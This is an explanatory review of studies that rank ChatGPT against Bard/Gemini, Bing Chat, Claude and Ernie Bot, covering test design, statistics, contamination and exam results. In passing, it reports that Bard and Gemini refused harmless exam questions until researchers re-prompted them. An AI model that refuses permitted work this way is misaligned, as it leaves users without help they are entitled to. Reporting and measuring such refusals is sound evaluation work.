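# Comparing ChatGPT with rival chatbots for study and professional work: what the studies show

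## The chatbots compared and how a comparison is built

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in writing. Chatbots of the 2020s run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one word at a time. Since early 2023, researchers have run hundreds of studies that put the same questions to ChatGPT and its rivals and rank the answers. The questions come from sources such as professional exams, university assignments and patients' concerns. Most readers of the rankings have a practical decision to make, such as which tool a student or a nurse should use. How much a ranking helps them depends on what the researchers tested and how they scored it.

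### The products

OpenAI, an American AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview (OpenAI, 2022). It ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series and had no internet access, so it declined questions about current topics, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. In March 2023 OpenAI added a stronger model, GPT-4, for paying subscribers, so a score for "ChatGPT" from that spring can belong to either model. In February, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had released Bing Chat, which combined an OpenAI model with Microsoft's own search engine and became the fourth chatbot in many studies.

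Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. Baidu (2023) announced that only invited users could try it at first, though companies could apply to connect their own software to it. TechNode (2023) reported 30,000 such applications within an hour, and no date for opening the chatbot to the public. Google released Bard on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain who signed up. Hsiao and Collins, two Google vice-presidents, described it in *Try Bard and share your feedback* (2023) as an early experiment running on a lightweight version of the company's LaMDA model.

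Researchers have paid far less attention to Ernie Bot than to the American chatbots. In *A Systematic Review and Comprehensive Analysis of Pioneering AI Chatbot Models*, Wangsa, Karim and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 papers, of which 24 mentioned ChatGPT, 21 Bard and only 2 Ernie. Researchers outside China often could not sign up for Ernie.

All four companies have since replaced the models, and two have renamed their chatbots. Google moved Bard to PaLM 2 in May 2023 and to Gemini Pro that December, then renamed the chatbot Gemini on 8 February 2024. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat Copilot. Baidu kept the name Ernie Bot through the releases of Ernie 4.0 in October 2023, Ernie 4.5 in March 2025 and Ernie 5.0 in January 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu also made every tier of the chatbot free when it released Ernie 4.5.

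ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, and by the end of 2026 the company's models have reached the GPT-6 series. Google uses the name Gemini for both its chatbot and its models, which are in their fourth generation. Baidu's Ernie Bot is available on a website and, according to KrASIA, through a button in the middle of Baidu's main app. Baidu's newest model is ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview. It reached developers on 11 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026), and Baidu released it for download two weeks later. However, The Decoder found the slightly older Ernie 5.1 on the chatbot's website, so anyone testing "Ernie" this winter has to choose between the two models.

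### Why a product is not a model

The chatbot product is what the user opens, and the model version is the language model behind it on a given date. Any of the several layers between the two can change an answer.

Chatbots also differ in whether they can search the web. ChatGPT could not at launch. Bard could, and on its first day Willison (2023), in *Google Bard is now live*, noticed that it ran searches without displaying them, whereas Bing Chat showed the user what it was looking for. For a question about last month's tax rules, access to a search engine may matter more than the quality of the model. The companies also add their own instructions before whatever the user types, on tone, length or topics to avoid, and the user normally doesn't see them.

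Chatbots also have a layer of filters, which make them decline to answer some requests. The studies call such a reply a refusal. OpenAI listed the ability to "reject inappropriate requests" among ChatGPT's features at launch. Ernie Bot's filters covered different topics. Journalists who tried it for Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie* found that it avoided political questions, wrote good Chinese and made factual errors.

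The model a chatbot uses can also depend on what the user pays. When Google renamed Bard as Gemini, free users got Pro 1.0, while subscribers at $19.99 a month got the larger Ultra 1.0 (Hsiao, 2024, *Bard becomes Gemini*). In the same month, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Copilot on GPT-4, according to Android Central's *Google rebrands Bard as Gemini* (2024). Free users could therefore get a better OpenAI model through Copilot than through ChatGPT.

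Even with all of this held fixed, the answer can vary. A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. If the program always took the likeliest word, Hsiao and Collins wrote, the replies would not be very creative, so Google left some room for chance. The same question, typed twice into the same product on the same afternoon, can therefore get a right answer and a wrong one. (The companies also update models without changing the product's name, which adds a slower kind of variation.)

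One early test suggests that these layers matter quite a lot. *War of the chatbots* (2023), by Rudolph and two co-authors, tested four chatbots across several university subjects. The paper's title also mentions Ernie, but the test covered only American products: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT with GPT-4, Bing Chat and Bard. The two versions of ChatGPT did best. Bing Chat and Bard both averaged an F, although Bing Chat also ran on GPT-4. The search results that Microsoft's software fed into the model may have hurt Bing Chat, or Microsoft's hidden instructions, or some limit on length, but a comparison of finished products cannot separate these. The evidence is also limited to one test in one spring. Still, it gives reason to question Wangsa and colleagues' decision a year later to leave Bing Chat out of their review because it relied on the same technology as ChatGPT. They also used the name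 "ChatGPT" for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though their discussion of findings covers some strengths of each version separately.

Researchers can remove most of the layers by using an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model without the chat page. This is a cleaner test of the model but a worse guide to what a student will see on a phone.

### From a question to a score

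In Google's launch post for Bard, Hsiao and Collins included one of the chatbot's mistakes as a warning. Asked to suggest some easy house plants, Bard listed the ZZ plant under the scientific name *Zamioculcas zamioculcas*. The correct name is *Zamioculcas zamiifolia*. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination, meaning a confident statement that the chatbot has made up. Suppose a researcher wants to use the house plant question to compare ChatGPT, Bard and Ernie Bot as sources of plant names.

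The tester first has to choose the product and version: free or paid, which model, on what date, and with or without search. The test measures whether the software can look up a subject such as a plant if search is on, and what the model retained from its training if search is off. Both are reasonable to test, but a table that mixes them compares unlike things.

She then needs a set of questions, since one plant is not enough to compare the chatbots, and it matters who picks them. When Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, declared in October 2023 that Ernie 4.0 had caught up with GPT-4, he supported the claim with an on-stage question-and-answer session that Fortune (2023) described as designed to showcase the model. A fairer method is to draw 100 plants at random from a list compiled for another purpose. She should also consider contamination, which means that her questions and their answers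 may already have been in a model's training data. Plant names certainly were, which is fine if she wants to test recall, but contamination is a problem when a published exam is meant to test reasoning. The format also matters, because blind guessing scores 25% on average when each question has four options.

The prompt is the text the chatbot receives, including any instructions around the question. Bard got the ZZ plant's scientific name wrong in a list of shopping suggestions, but might well have got it right if the user had asked for it directly. Asking in Chinese or adding "answer as a botanist" could also change the result. Researchers usually give every chatbot identical wording and start a new conversation for each question, because earlier messages become part of the prompt.

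Because of the randomness, she also has to decide how many attempts to allow. If a chatbot has a 70% chance of naming the ZZ plant correctly each time, and she asks three times in separate conversations, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. The chance of at least two correct answers is 78%, and the chance of three is 34%. The same chatbot would therefore appear much more capable to a researcher who accepts the best of three answers than to one who requires all three to be correct. Bard complicated this choice from the start because it often offered several drafts of a reply at once.

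Researchers then judge the answers against a reference standard, such as an official answer key, a professional guideline or the opinion of experts. For plant names, a botanical database is enough, though even here an old book may list the ZZ plant as *Zamioculcas loddigesii*, a name botanists have since dropped. In medicine or law, experts may disagree, so a low score can mean only that the chatbot's answer matched the view of experts other than those who set the standard.

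Either a person or a program scores the answers. A program that looks for an exact match would mark *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* wrong, while a human rater might award half a point because the first word, the genus, is right. For longer answers, raters often use a Likert scale, an ordered scale that might run from 1 (completely wrong) to 6 (completely right). Two or more raters should work independently so that the researcher can report how often they agree.

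The raters should also not know which chatbot wrote each answer. This is called blinding, and it guards against raters who expect ChatGPT to win and so judge its answers generously. Blinding is difficult because an answer's format can reveal its source. Bing Chat, for example, attached links to its answers, and regular users would recognise the layout, so a careful researcher removes links and formatting first. That also removes something a real user would have found helpful, but there is no obvious way to avoid this.

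Researchers also need a rule for counting refusals, preferably one chosen before they see the results. If a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20, its accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) is 60% when refusals count as wrong and 75% (60 out of 80) when they are left out. Some researchers ask again until they get an answer, which produces another figure. Refusals are rare for questions about plant names but more common for questions about drug doses or Chinese politics.

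Last comes the statistic. Suppose one chatbot names 70 of the 100 plants correctly. Another 100 plants would have given a slightly different score, and a confidence interval expresses how different: it is the range of true values compatible with the measured score, given how few questions there were. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the usual approximation for a 95% interval is

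*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* at 0.70 and *n* at 100 this gives 61% to 79%. Halving the width takes four times as many questions.

If a second chatbot gets 62 right, it trails the first by eight points. Because both answered the same questions, whether chance could explain the gap depends on the plants on which they differed. If only the first chatbot was right on 14 plants and only the second on 6, chance could easily account for the gap, since 20 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time. This calculation covers only the chance involved in choosing the plants, and doesn't correct for errors in the answer key or a list of plants that nobody grows.

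### Three meanings of quality

So far "better" has meant "more often correct". That is the easiest kind of quality to measure, and exam studies measure little else.

Readers may judge an answer by how much they like it rather than by its accuracy. Someone choosing a plant for a dark office wants to know that the ZZ plant tolerates low light and needs little water. They may prefer a friendly reply that tells them this over a bare Latin name, even if the friendly reply gets the Latin wrong. Companies like to cite such preferences. When Google launched the paid version of Gemini, Hsiao wrote that outside raters in blind evaluations had made it "the most preferred chatbot" against leading alternatives. Blinding the raters was good practice, but the announcement doesn't give the number of raters or questions, and the result doesn't show that Gemini was more accurate. In Semafor's round-up *Here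 are the early reviews for new AI bots* (2023), one reviewer found Bard fluent and fast but "hit-and-miss" on facts.

The third meaning is how well the person who used the tool did, such as whether the botany student with a chatbot did better in an exam that she sat without it, or whether the nurseryman labelled his stock with fewer mistakes or in less time. Grading chatbot answers can't settle this, because people choose what to ask, catch some errors and overlook others, and sometimes ignore good advice. A professional gardener would spot the mistake in *Zamioculcas zamioculcas* at once and come to no harm, while a student might copy a correct name and forget it by the evening. To measure this kind of quality, researchers need a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to different tools, or to none, and compares how they do.

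## Multiple-choice exams with an official answer key

Many of the early rankings came from exams. The researcher takes a multiple-choice paper with an official answer key, pastes each question into each chatbot, records its answer and counts how many match the key. No expert has to judge an answer, so blinding and disagreement between raters hardly matter. The exam usually comes with a pass mark and often with the scores of real candidates. Two people can also collect all the answers in a day.

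A drawback of scoring against an answer key is that researchers learn little beyond which option the chatbot chose. One question in a Belgian medical exam asked for the risk that a 40-year-old woman will have a child with Down syndrome. Bard wrote "about 1 in 100 (3%)" and chose 3%. ChatGPT wrote "1 in 100 or 10%" and chose 10%. The correct option was 1%, so neither chatbot got the mark, although both had given the correct figure of 1 in 100.

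### Medical exams

For *Microsoft Bing outperforms five other generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2024), Morreel, Verhoeven and colleagues tested the chatbots in June 2023 on that question and 94 others from the exam that medical students at the University of Antwerp must pass to qualify. They dropped seven of the exam's 102 questions, two because they had images or tables and five because they applied only to Belgium and the Netherlands, and machine-translated the rest into English. None of the questions was online, so they should not have been in the chatbots' training data.

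Bing Chat and GPT-4 each answered 72 questions correctly (76%). ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, got 64 (67%), as did Claude+, the paid chatbot of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's lighter Claude Instant got 60 (63%) and Bard 58 (61%). The students had averaged 61%. Despite the paper's title, then, Bing Chat tied with GPT-4. Morreel and colleagues preferred it because it gave fewer wrong answers, 13 against 18, while ten of its replies were missing, unclear or undecided. (Their text gives GPT-4 25 wrong answers, but in their table that number belongs to ChatGPT.)

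Bard initially declined to answer 13 questions. The researchers found by accident that the words "please regenerate draft" could produce an answer, and they tried this up to five times per question. Bard then answered seven correctly and two incorrectly, and still refused four. Without the extra attempts, it would have scored 54%.

On the 13 hardest questions, the students averaged 32% and ChatGPT 77%. The comparison put the students at a disadvantage, because a question counted as hard if fewer than 30% of them had answered it correctly. Choosing questions this way more or less guarantees a low student score, whereas the chatbots' own mistakes had no effect on which questions were chosen.

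GPT-4 did better still that autumn. Abbas, Rehman and Rehman (2024), in *Comparing the Performance of Popular Large Language Models*, took 163 sample questions from the website of the National Board of Medical Examiners, which sets exams for American medical students. They entered each question once, without added instructions. GPT-4 answered all 163 correctly, Claude 138 (84.7%), GPT-3.5 134 (82.2%) and Bard 123 (75.5%). The American questions may have been easier than the Belgian ones, and they had not been machine-translated. They were also free to download, so the models may have been trained on them.

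*Performance of ChatGPT and Bard on the medical licensing examinations varies across different cultures* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used official sample questions from the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China. It reported scores of 90.9% for GPT-4o, 87.1% for GPT-4, 67.2% for GPT-3.5 and 60.9% for Bard.

Chen and colleagues date the study to June 2023 in both the abstract and the methods section of the journal's version, but that can't be right for all four models, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The journal received the manuscript on 14 June 2024. A misprint for June 2024 would explain GPT-4o but not Bard, which Google had renamed four months earlier. It's more likely that they tested three models in 2023 and added GPT-4o the next year, since their discussion still refers in places to "three LLMs". If so, the ranking compares a Google chatbot from mid-2023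 with an OpenAI model from a year later.

Their percentages also leave out every question that a chatbot did not answer. Bard answered 516 of 592 questions and got 314 right, which is 60.9% of those it answered but 53.0% of the total. On the second part of the American exam it answered only 90 of 120, so its score there would drop from 55.6% to 41.7% if unanswered questions counted as wrong. GPT-3.5's overall score would fall from 67.2% to 61.5%, mostly because the team left out questions with images, which it could not read. Leaving them out is fair to the model, but it makes the score less useful to a student whose exam includes X-rays.

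GPT-4o answered 23 more questions correctly than GPT-4, and 21 of those 23 came from the Chinese-language exam. On the three English-language exams, the two models scored almost the same, with GPT-4o at 92.7% and GPT-4 at 92.5%.

### Law exams

The early results in law look much the same. LawNext's *Generative AI Having Already Passed the Bar Exam* (2023) describes a test that LegalOn Technologies, a legal software company, ran using questions modelled on the American legal ethics exam. GPT-4 scored highest, at 74%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2.

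*LegalScore* (Caparroz, Roitman and colleagues, 2025), a later and far larger Brazilian test, ran 14 models through ten sittings of the bar exam's multiple-choice stage, each with 80 questions. The testing took place between October and early December 2024, with instructions in Portuguese. Summed over the ten sittings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 676 of 800 questions correctly (84.5%), GPT-4o 664 (83.0%), Gemini 1.5 Pro 611 (76.4%) and GPT-3.5 437 (54.6%). The pass mark is 50%, and GPT-3.5 failed only one sitting.

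Gemini often gave no answer, probably because its filters mistook invented cases for real legal problems. The researchers then told it that a candidate has to choose an option. They also converted the marks into an index that always gives the best model (here Claude) 10 and the worst (GPT-3.5) 0, however close their marks. A reader who sees only the index would not guess that GPT-3.5 passed nine exams out of ten.

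### Newer results

By 2026 the top scores on such exams had passed 90%. On 17 April 2026, Cho and Sekaran gave three chatbots 83 official sample questions from the exam that British neurologists take during specialist training (*Comparison of Large Language Model Performance*, 2026). ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini Pro each answered 78 correctly (94.0%), and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 66 (79.5%). The pass mark in the 2025 exam was 55.5%. Cho and Sekaran list a "thinking mode", in which a model works through a problem at length before it replies, for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude. If Claude ran without one, that may explain part of its lower score.

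| Exam | Date of test | Questions | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp medical exam (Morreel and colleagues) | June 2023 | 95 | GPT-4 76%, GPT-3.5 67% | Bard 61% | Claude+ 67% |
| US medical sample questions (Abbas and colleagues) | October 2023 | 163 | GPT-4 100%, GPT-3.5 82% | Bard 75% | Claude 85% |
| Brazilian bar exam (Caparroz and colleagues) | late 2024 | 800 | GPT-4o 83% | Gemini 1.5 Pro 76% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85% |
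| UK neurology sample questions (Cho and Sekaran) | April 2026 | 83 | ChatGPT 5.5 94% | Gemini Pro 94% | Claude Opus 4.6 80% |

Percentages from different rows can't be compared directly because the exams differ in difficulty. The order within a row is more informative. Google's chatbot came last in both medical tests of 2023 but shared first place in 2026. The early papers tested Bard, so their results are a poor reason to avoid Google's chatbot now.

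The remaining mistakes are also of a different kind. For *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, a doctor and a medical student classified 78 of the errors that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and xAI's Grok-4 made on the Japanese national medical exam. In 32, the model had misread an image, and in 15 it had put the wrong action first. In the other 31, it had chosen several options where the exam allowed only one, and the correct option was always among them.

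### Chance, and the value of asking the same questions

A chatbot that scores 80% on a 95-question exam has a 95% confidence interval of about 72% to 88% by the usual formula. Cutting the margin from 8 points to 4 would take 380 questions, more than most exams contain. The formula doesn't work for GPT-4's perfect score on the 163 American questions, because it gives a margin of zero. A chatbot that gets 1.8% of such questions wrong would still answer all 163 correctly about one time in twenty, so a perfect score is consistent with an error rate of nearly 2%.

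The Brazilian results show the same thing without a formula. Claude beat GPT-4o in five of the ten sittings, lost in three and tied in two. A researcher who used only the 34th exam would have reported that GPT-4o won, 71 to 67, while one who used only the 36th would have reported that Claude won, 75 to 67. Over all 800 questions, the two models' scores differ by 1.5 points.

Most published comparisons rest on a single exam of that size, so it pays to compare the answers question by question. In the neurology test, ChatGPT and Gemini were both right on 76 questions and both wrong on three. They differed on four:

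- ChatGPT missed the typical visual symptom of a swollen optic nerve, and Gemini got it right.
- ChatGPT diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in a soldier two weeks after an explosion. Gemini chose adjustment disorder, the official answer, presumably because two weeks is too soon for the other diagnosis.
- Gemini missed a case of Huntington's disease that ChatGPT recognised.
- Gemini blamed a torn neck artery for a woman's dizziness after a road accident. ChatGPT chose the official answer, a harmless form of vertigo.

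The other 79 questions contain no information about which chatbot is better. An unpaired calculation, which treats the two scores as if they came from separate exams, still counts them as a source of uncertainty, since an easy set of questions might have flattered one chatbot and a hard set might have hurt the other. With a shared exam this can't happen, because an easy question helps both and drops out of the difference. If *b* is the number of questions that only the first chatbot got right, *c* the number that only the second got right, and *n* the total, the margin for the difference between their scores is roughly

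1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* and *c* both 2 and *n* at 83, the formula gives 4.7 points either way, against 7.2 for the unpaired calculation. Four questions are very few for such a formula, so the 4.7 is only a rough figure. The tie is therefore better evidence of similar ability than the separate scores suggest, though the true difference could still be several points.

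ChatGPT and Claude differed on 14 questions, with ChatGPT correct on 13 and Claude on 1. McNemar's test treats these questions as tosses of a fair coin, which would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. An unpaired test on the same scores gives about 0.6%. Claude's deficit remained clear after Cho and Sekaran corrected for making three comparisons.

In their Antwerp study, Morreel and colleagues used unpaired tests and found a p-value of 0.03 for the gap between Bing Chat and Bard. They report no correction for multiple comparisons, although six chatbots make 15 pairs, and at the usual 0.05 threshold about one in twenty comparisons between equal chatbots will show a difference by chance. A paired test, which compares answers question by question, might have given a stronger result. The answers to each question are worth publishing because they would settle whether the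 gap is statistically significant.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

None of these margins are corrected for contamination. Cho and Sekaran list it among their limitations because they used published sample questions and could not check whether the models had trained on them.

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes past American bar exam questions that the examiners have released. The same questions are in a public collection of training material for language models, so a model may well have learned from them. The researchers therefore report separate results for a second set of questions, which they took from a 2013 commercial workbook and have not released.

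Training on material of this sort can raise a score a good deal. Washington State University's *ChatGPT errors show it cannot replace finance professionals, yet* describes Fairhurst and Greene's test of ChatGPT, Bard and Meta's Llama on questions from American securities licensing exams. GPT-4 was 18 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the others. After the researchers gave GPT-3.5 extra training on examples of correct answers with explanations, it came close to GPT-4. Such deliberate training differs from including stray exam papers in a huge body of text, but the result shows that a large gap between two models can come from differences in their training material.

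Changing the questions is one way to test for memorised answers. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, researchers drew 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked each one, 68 were left. Six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered both versions. A model that has only learned to connect a question with a familiar phrase will no longer find that phrase among the options. *A recent evaluation on the performance of LLMs on radiation oncology physics* describes a similar experiment, in which researchers also shuffled the options five times so that remembering the letter would not help either.

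Pairing old and new versions of each question makes even 68 questions quite informative. If a model lost ten correct answers and gained two, its score would fall by 12 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 4% of the time. The reason for the fall would be less clear. "None of the other answers" makes a question harder for people too, because they have to be sure that every other option is wrong. A drop in the score therefore combines the loss of a memorised cue with the extra difficulty, and separating the two would require human candidates to sit both versions.

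Questions the models cannot have seen make a cleaner test. GPT-4 scored 76% on Antwerp's unpublished exam, well above the students, so memorised questions can't be the whole explanation for its good results. The newest exam in the Brazilian data dates from July 2024, two months after the first release of GPT-4o. If old papers in the training data had raised the models' scores, they should have done worse on this one. GPT-4o got 69 out of 80, against an average of 66.4 over all ten sittings, and Claude got 68 against 67.6. Gemini fell to 58 from an average of 61.1, but its scores varied at least as much between other sittings. One exam is weak evidence, and new questions often resemble old ones. Still, the chance that models have seen the questions before seems more a reason to distrust a perfect score, or a narrow lead on published questions, than to dismiss exam results altogether.

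### What an exam leaves out of the job

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had beaten 90% of candidates in the American bar exam. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) had tested an early version on the entire exam, including the essays, in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. On the multiple-choice part, the model clearly outscored both human candidates and OpenAI's earlier models.

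The dispute that followed was over GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking. A percentile depends on who else took the exam, so the same answers can rank high in one group and in the middle of another. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) re-examined the comparison group. According to Predictive Analytics World's summary, the group contained too many people who had already failed at least once, and such people tend to score lower than candidates in general. This made the claim about GPT-4's ranking too strong but did not change the quality of its answers.

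Martínez's second reason for doubt was that essays make up half of the bar exam, and GPT-4 had done poorly in other exams that involve writing. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored between the 14th and 44th percentiles in a school-leaving exam in English language, between the 8th and 22nd in English literature, and around the 54th in the writing section of a test for graduate school applicants. It had not improved on GPT-3.5's percentile in any of the three.

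*Caveat Lector* (2024), which cites Martínez and an earlier critique by Kapoor and colleagues, goes further and argues that even an honest pass would be little evidence of how well GPT-4 could do legal work. GPT-4 answered multiple-choice questions about contracts and evidence, but it did not have to draft a contract, question a witness or gather evidence. The paper concedes that the result was impressive, given that parts of the exam required memos on complicated cases.

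In the Indian study *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, Juvekar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) gave a range of models several years of official multiple-choice papers. On the 200-mark preliminary exam for judges in Delhi, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 182.5 marks, GPT-5 Chat 162.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 150.7. The top human candidates had averaged 162.7, the same as GPT-5 Chat and about 20 marks below Gemini.

The researchers then tested models on the essay exam for lawyers who want to file cases in India's Supreme Court. Five lawyers with that qualification marked answers by the best candidate of 2023 and three models, including Gemini but not GPT-5, without knowing which were which. Over three papers, every marker gave the human a higher total than Gemini, by between 9 and 50 marks. The markers complained of missing precedents, padding and answers that strayed from the question. The researchers excluded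 a fourth paper, on drafting, because in a trial run the examiner had found Gemini's draft too far from the required format to mark.

This comparison disadvantages the models in two ways. The human was the best candidate of the year, so a model could score lower and still earn a good pass. The blinding was also imperfect, since some answers opened with phrases such as "In my capacity as a legal AI", and markers would find it hard to grade those as if a lawyer had written them.

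The multiple-choice results did, however, largely predict how three of the models ranked on the essays. Gemini had beaten DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, on all the multiple-choice papers, and DeepSeek had beaten Gemma 3 27B, a small model from Google. Every essay marker also put Gemini first of the three, and none put Gemma above DeepSeek, though one had them equal. These models were far apart in ability, so the result may not extend to close rivals such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Still, it suggests that a multiple-choice exam is better at showing which of two chatbots is stronger than whether either could do a lawyer's job.

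### Marks for guessing

Most of these studies award one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so there is no penalty for guessing. With four options, a chatbot that can answer a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. A score of 76% therefore corresponds to being able to answer 68% of the questions, and a score of 61% to 48%. Guessing adds more to the weaker chatbot's score, which in this example narrows the gap from 20 percentage points to 15.

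The Antwerp exam deducts a full mark for choosing an option that would endanger the patient and gives a third of a mark for some second-best answers. Twenty of the questions included a dangerous option. When Morreel and colleagues applied these rules, no chatbot's score changed by more than about a point. Every chatbot except Bard had chosen one dangerous option, but the marks for second-best answers offset the lost mark.

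The Indian exams deduct a quarter of a mark for each wrong answer, and Juvekar and colleagues told the models this. The deduction is too small to discourage guessing on a question with four options, because a blind guess still earns an average of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 of a mark. A deduction of a third of a mark would reduce that average to zero.

If every chatbot answers every question, a uniform penalty for wrong answers can't change their ranking, because the one with the most right answers also has the fewest wrong ones. The order can change only when some chatbots leave more questions unanswered than others. In Antwerp, Bing Chat and GPT-4 tied with 72 right answers each, but Bing Chat would have led by 67.7 to 66 if each wrong answer had lost a third of a mark. In Brazil, the researchers pressed Gemini until it chose an option, so their scores don't reflect the questions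 it had first declined.

The difference is larger for a user. GPT-5 Chat's 162.7 marks in the Delhi exam could come from about 170 right answers and 30 wrong ones, or from about 163 right answers and 37 blanks. A lawyer who has to check each answer before relying on it would much prefer blanks to wrong answers.

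## Tests in Chinese and Baidu's chatbot

Rudolph and his co-authors wanted to include Ernie Bot in their test of university subjects but, like many researchers outside China in 2023, could not get access to it, even with help sought from academics in Hong Kong and mainland China. They called the resulting test "involuntarily US-centric". Bloomberg's reporters could not get access either.

The American chatbots posed obstacles too. OpenAI's models were officially unavailable in mainland China, and Bard could not yet handle Chinese. When Rudolph's team asked it about an article in Chinese, it replied that it was still learning more languages. In February 2024 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2024) did compare six chatbots on a school maths problem with two correct answers. Ernie found one answer, Bing Chat found the other and Bard found neither, but a single problem is far too little to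 rank them.

China approved its first batch of chatbots for general release, including Baidu's Ernie, in August 2023, according to Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). The studies that include Ernie come mostly from Chinese hospitals and universities. Researchers there can judge answers written in Chinese and tend to use Chinese exams, so Ernie has mostly been tested in conditions that may favor it.

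### Baidu's claims and who chose the questions

In March 2023 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said Ernie Bot was "two months behind" ChatGPT. He later said that closing a two-month gap could take a short time or forever, according to the South China Morning Post. In late June Baidu announced that its new model, Ernie 3.5, had overtaken ChatGPT in overall ability and GPT-4 in several Chinese-language skills. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Baidu based the claim on a test by a state newspaper, China Science Daily.

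The newspaper had used three existing sets of questions. IBTimes UK's *Baidu's Ernie Bot makes significant strides, beats ChatGPT on key tests* gives the result for each:

- On questions from college entrance and professional exams, Ernie 3.5 beat both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in Chinese. In English it beat ChatGPT but not GPT-4.
- On more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions with a Chinese focus, covering over 50 subjects, it beat both.
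- On a set from American universities, it lost to both.

The same model therefore came first, second or third, depending on the questions. Baidu's announcement was accurate about Chinese, but its claim about "overall ability" depended on how much weight the newspaper gave each set of questions.

The Xinhua Institute, a think tank belonging to China's state news agency, reached a less flattering result that year. It ranked Ernie first among four Chinese chatbots but behind both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Besides exam questions, the institute tested how well a chatbot could help journalists, designers or lawyers, and it conceded "a certain degree of subjectivity". In a separate test, Clue, a Chinese website that follows AI research, ranked two other Chinese chatbots above Ernie, but still below OpenAI's models. The testers may have used different versions of Ernie, and they also judged the chatbots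 by different criteria.

Li demonstrated Ernie 4.0 on stage that October, using questions he had chosen himself, and called the model "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". He asked about buying property, set some maths problems and had Ernie write a martial arts novel.

### Exams in Chinese

On Chinese exams, later tests by outsiders supported Li. These tests most often use China's medical licensing exam, which has 600 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 360. On one full set, Ernie Bot 4.0 answered 503 questions correctly (83.8%). GPT-4, the model Li had compared it with, answered 434 (72.3%), and OpenAI's later GPT-4o matched Ernie's 503.

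In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Non-English Context*, Yao, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the 2023 exam between August and October 2024. Baichuan, a Chinese model whose makers had given it extra medical training in Chinese, scored highest with 86.7%. GPT-4o scored 83.8%, and Ernie 3.5, by then more than a year old, scored 80.8%. Meta's Llama 3 failed with 48%.

The 2023 questions were online, so the models might have been trained on them. To check, three physicians wrote 100 new questions in the same style. Baichuan scored 87% on these and GPT-4o 84%, almost exactly as before, and Yao and colleagues took this as evidence against memorised answers. However, Llama's score rose from 48% to 74%, and that of Kimi, another Chinese model, rose from 76% to 85%. The new questions may have been easier, which could hide a drop in scores from losing memorised answers.

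Yao and colleagues also suggest using Baichuan and GPT-4o together, with the user accepting an answer when the two models agree and deciding personally when they don't. The researchers calculate that this could give an accuracy of 94.2%, which is the share of questions that at least one of the two models got right. Both were right on 458 questions, both were wrong on 35, and only one was right on the other 107. To reach 94.2%, the user would have to pick the correct answer in all 107 of those cases, which would be hard for someone who needed a chatbot's help. Adding Ernie as a third model raises the maximum to 96.3%, on the same assumption.

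Ernie's largest lead is on school questions. *E-EVAL* (Hou, Ao and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots on 4,351 multiple-choice questions from Chinese primary, middle and high schools. Ernie Bot 4.0 averaged 85.5%, the earlier Ernie Bot 75.9%, GPT-4 70.6% and ChatGPT 54.6%. Alibaba's Qwen-72B did best, with 88.9%.

GPT-4's average of 70.6% is inconsistent with the scores Hou and colleagues give it by school level, which are 81.9% for primary school, 76.8% for middle school and 70.6% for high school. Their separate scores for arts and science subjects do fit the 70.6% average, so the mistake is probably in the school-level scores. Even if those are right, Ernie 4.0 still leads by about ten points.

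Models with high averages still made some strange errors. In one primary school question, four runners finished in 106 seconds, 1 minute 15 seconds, 92 seconds and 1 minute 50 seconds, and the models had to pick the fastest. Qwen, Ernie 4.0 and the third-placed model all chose the runner with 92 seconds. Ernie correctly converted 1 minute 15 seconds to 75 seconds, but then ranked 75 as the highest of the four numbers, above 110. All three solved a much harder high school problem about logarithms.

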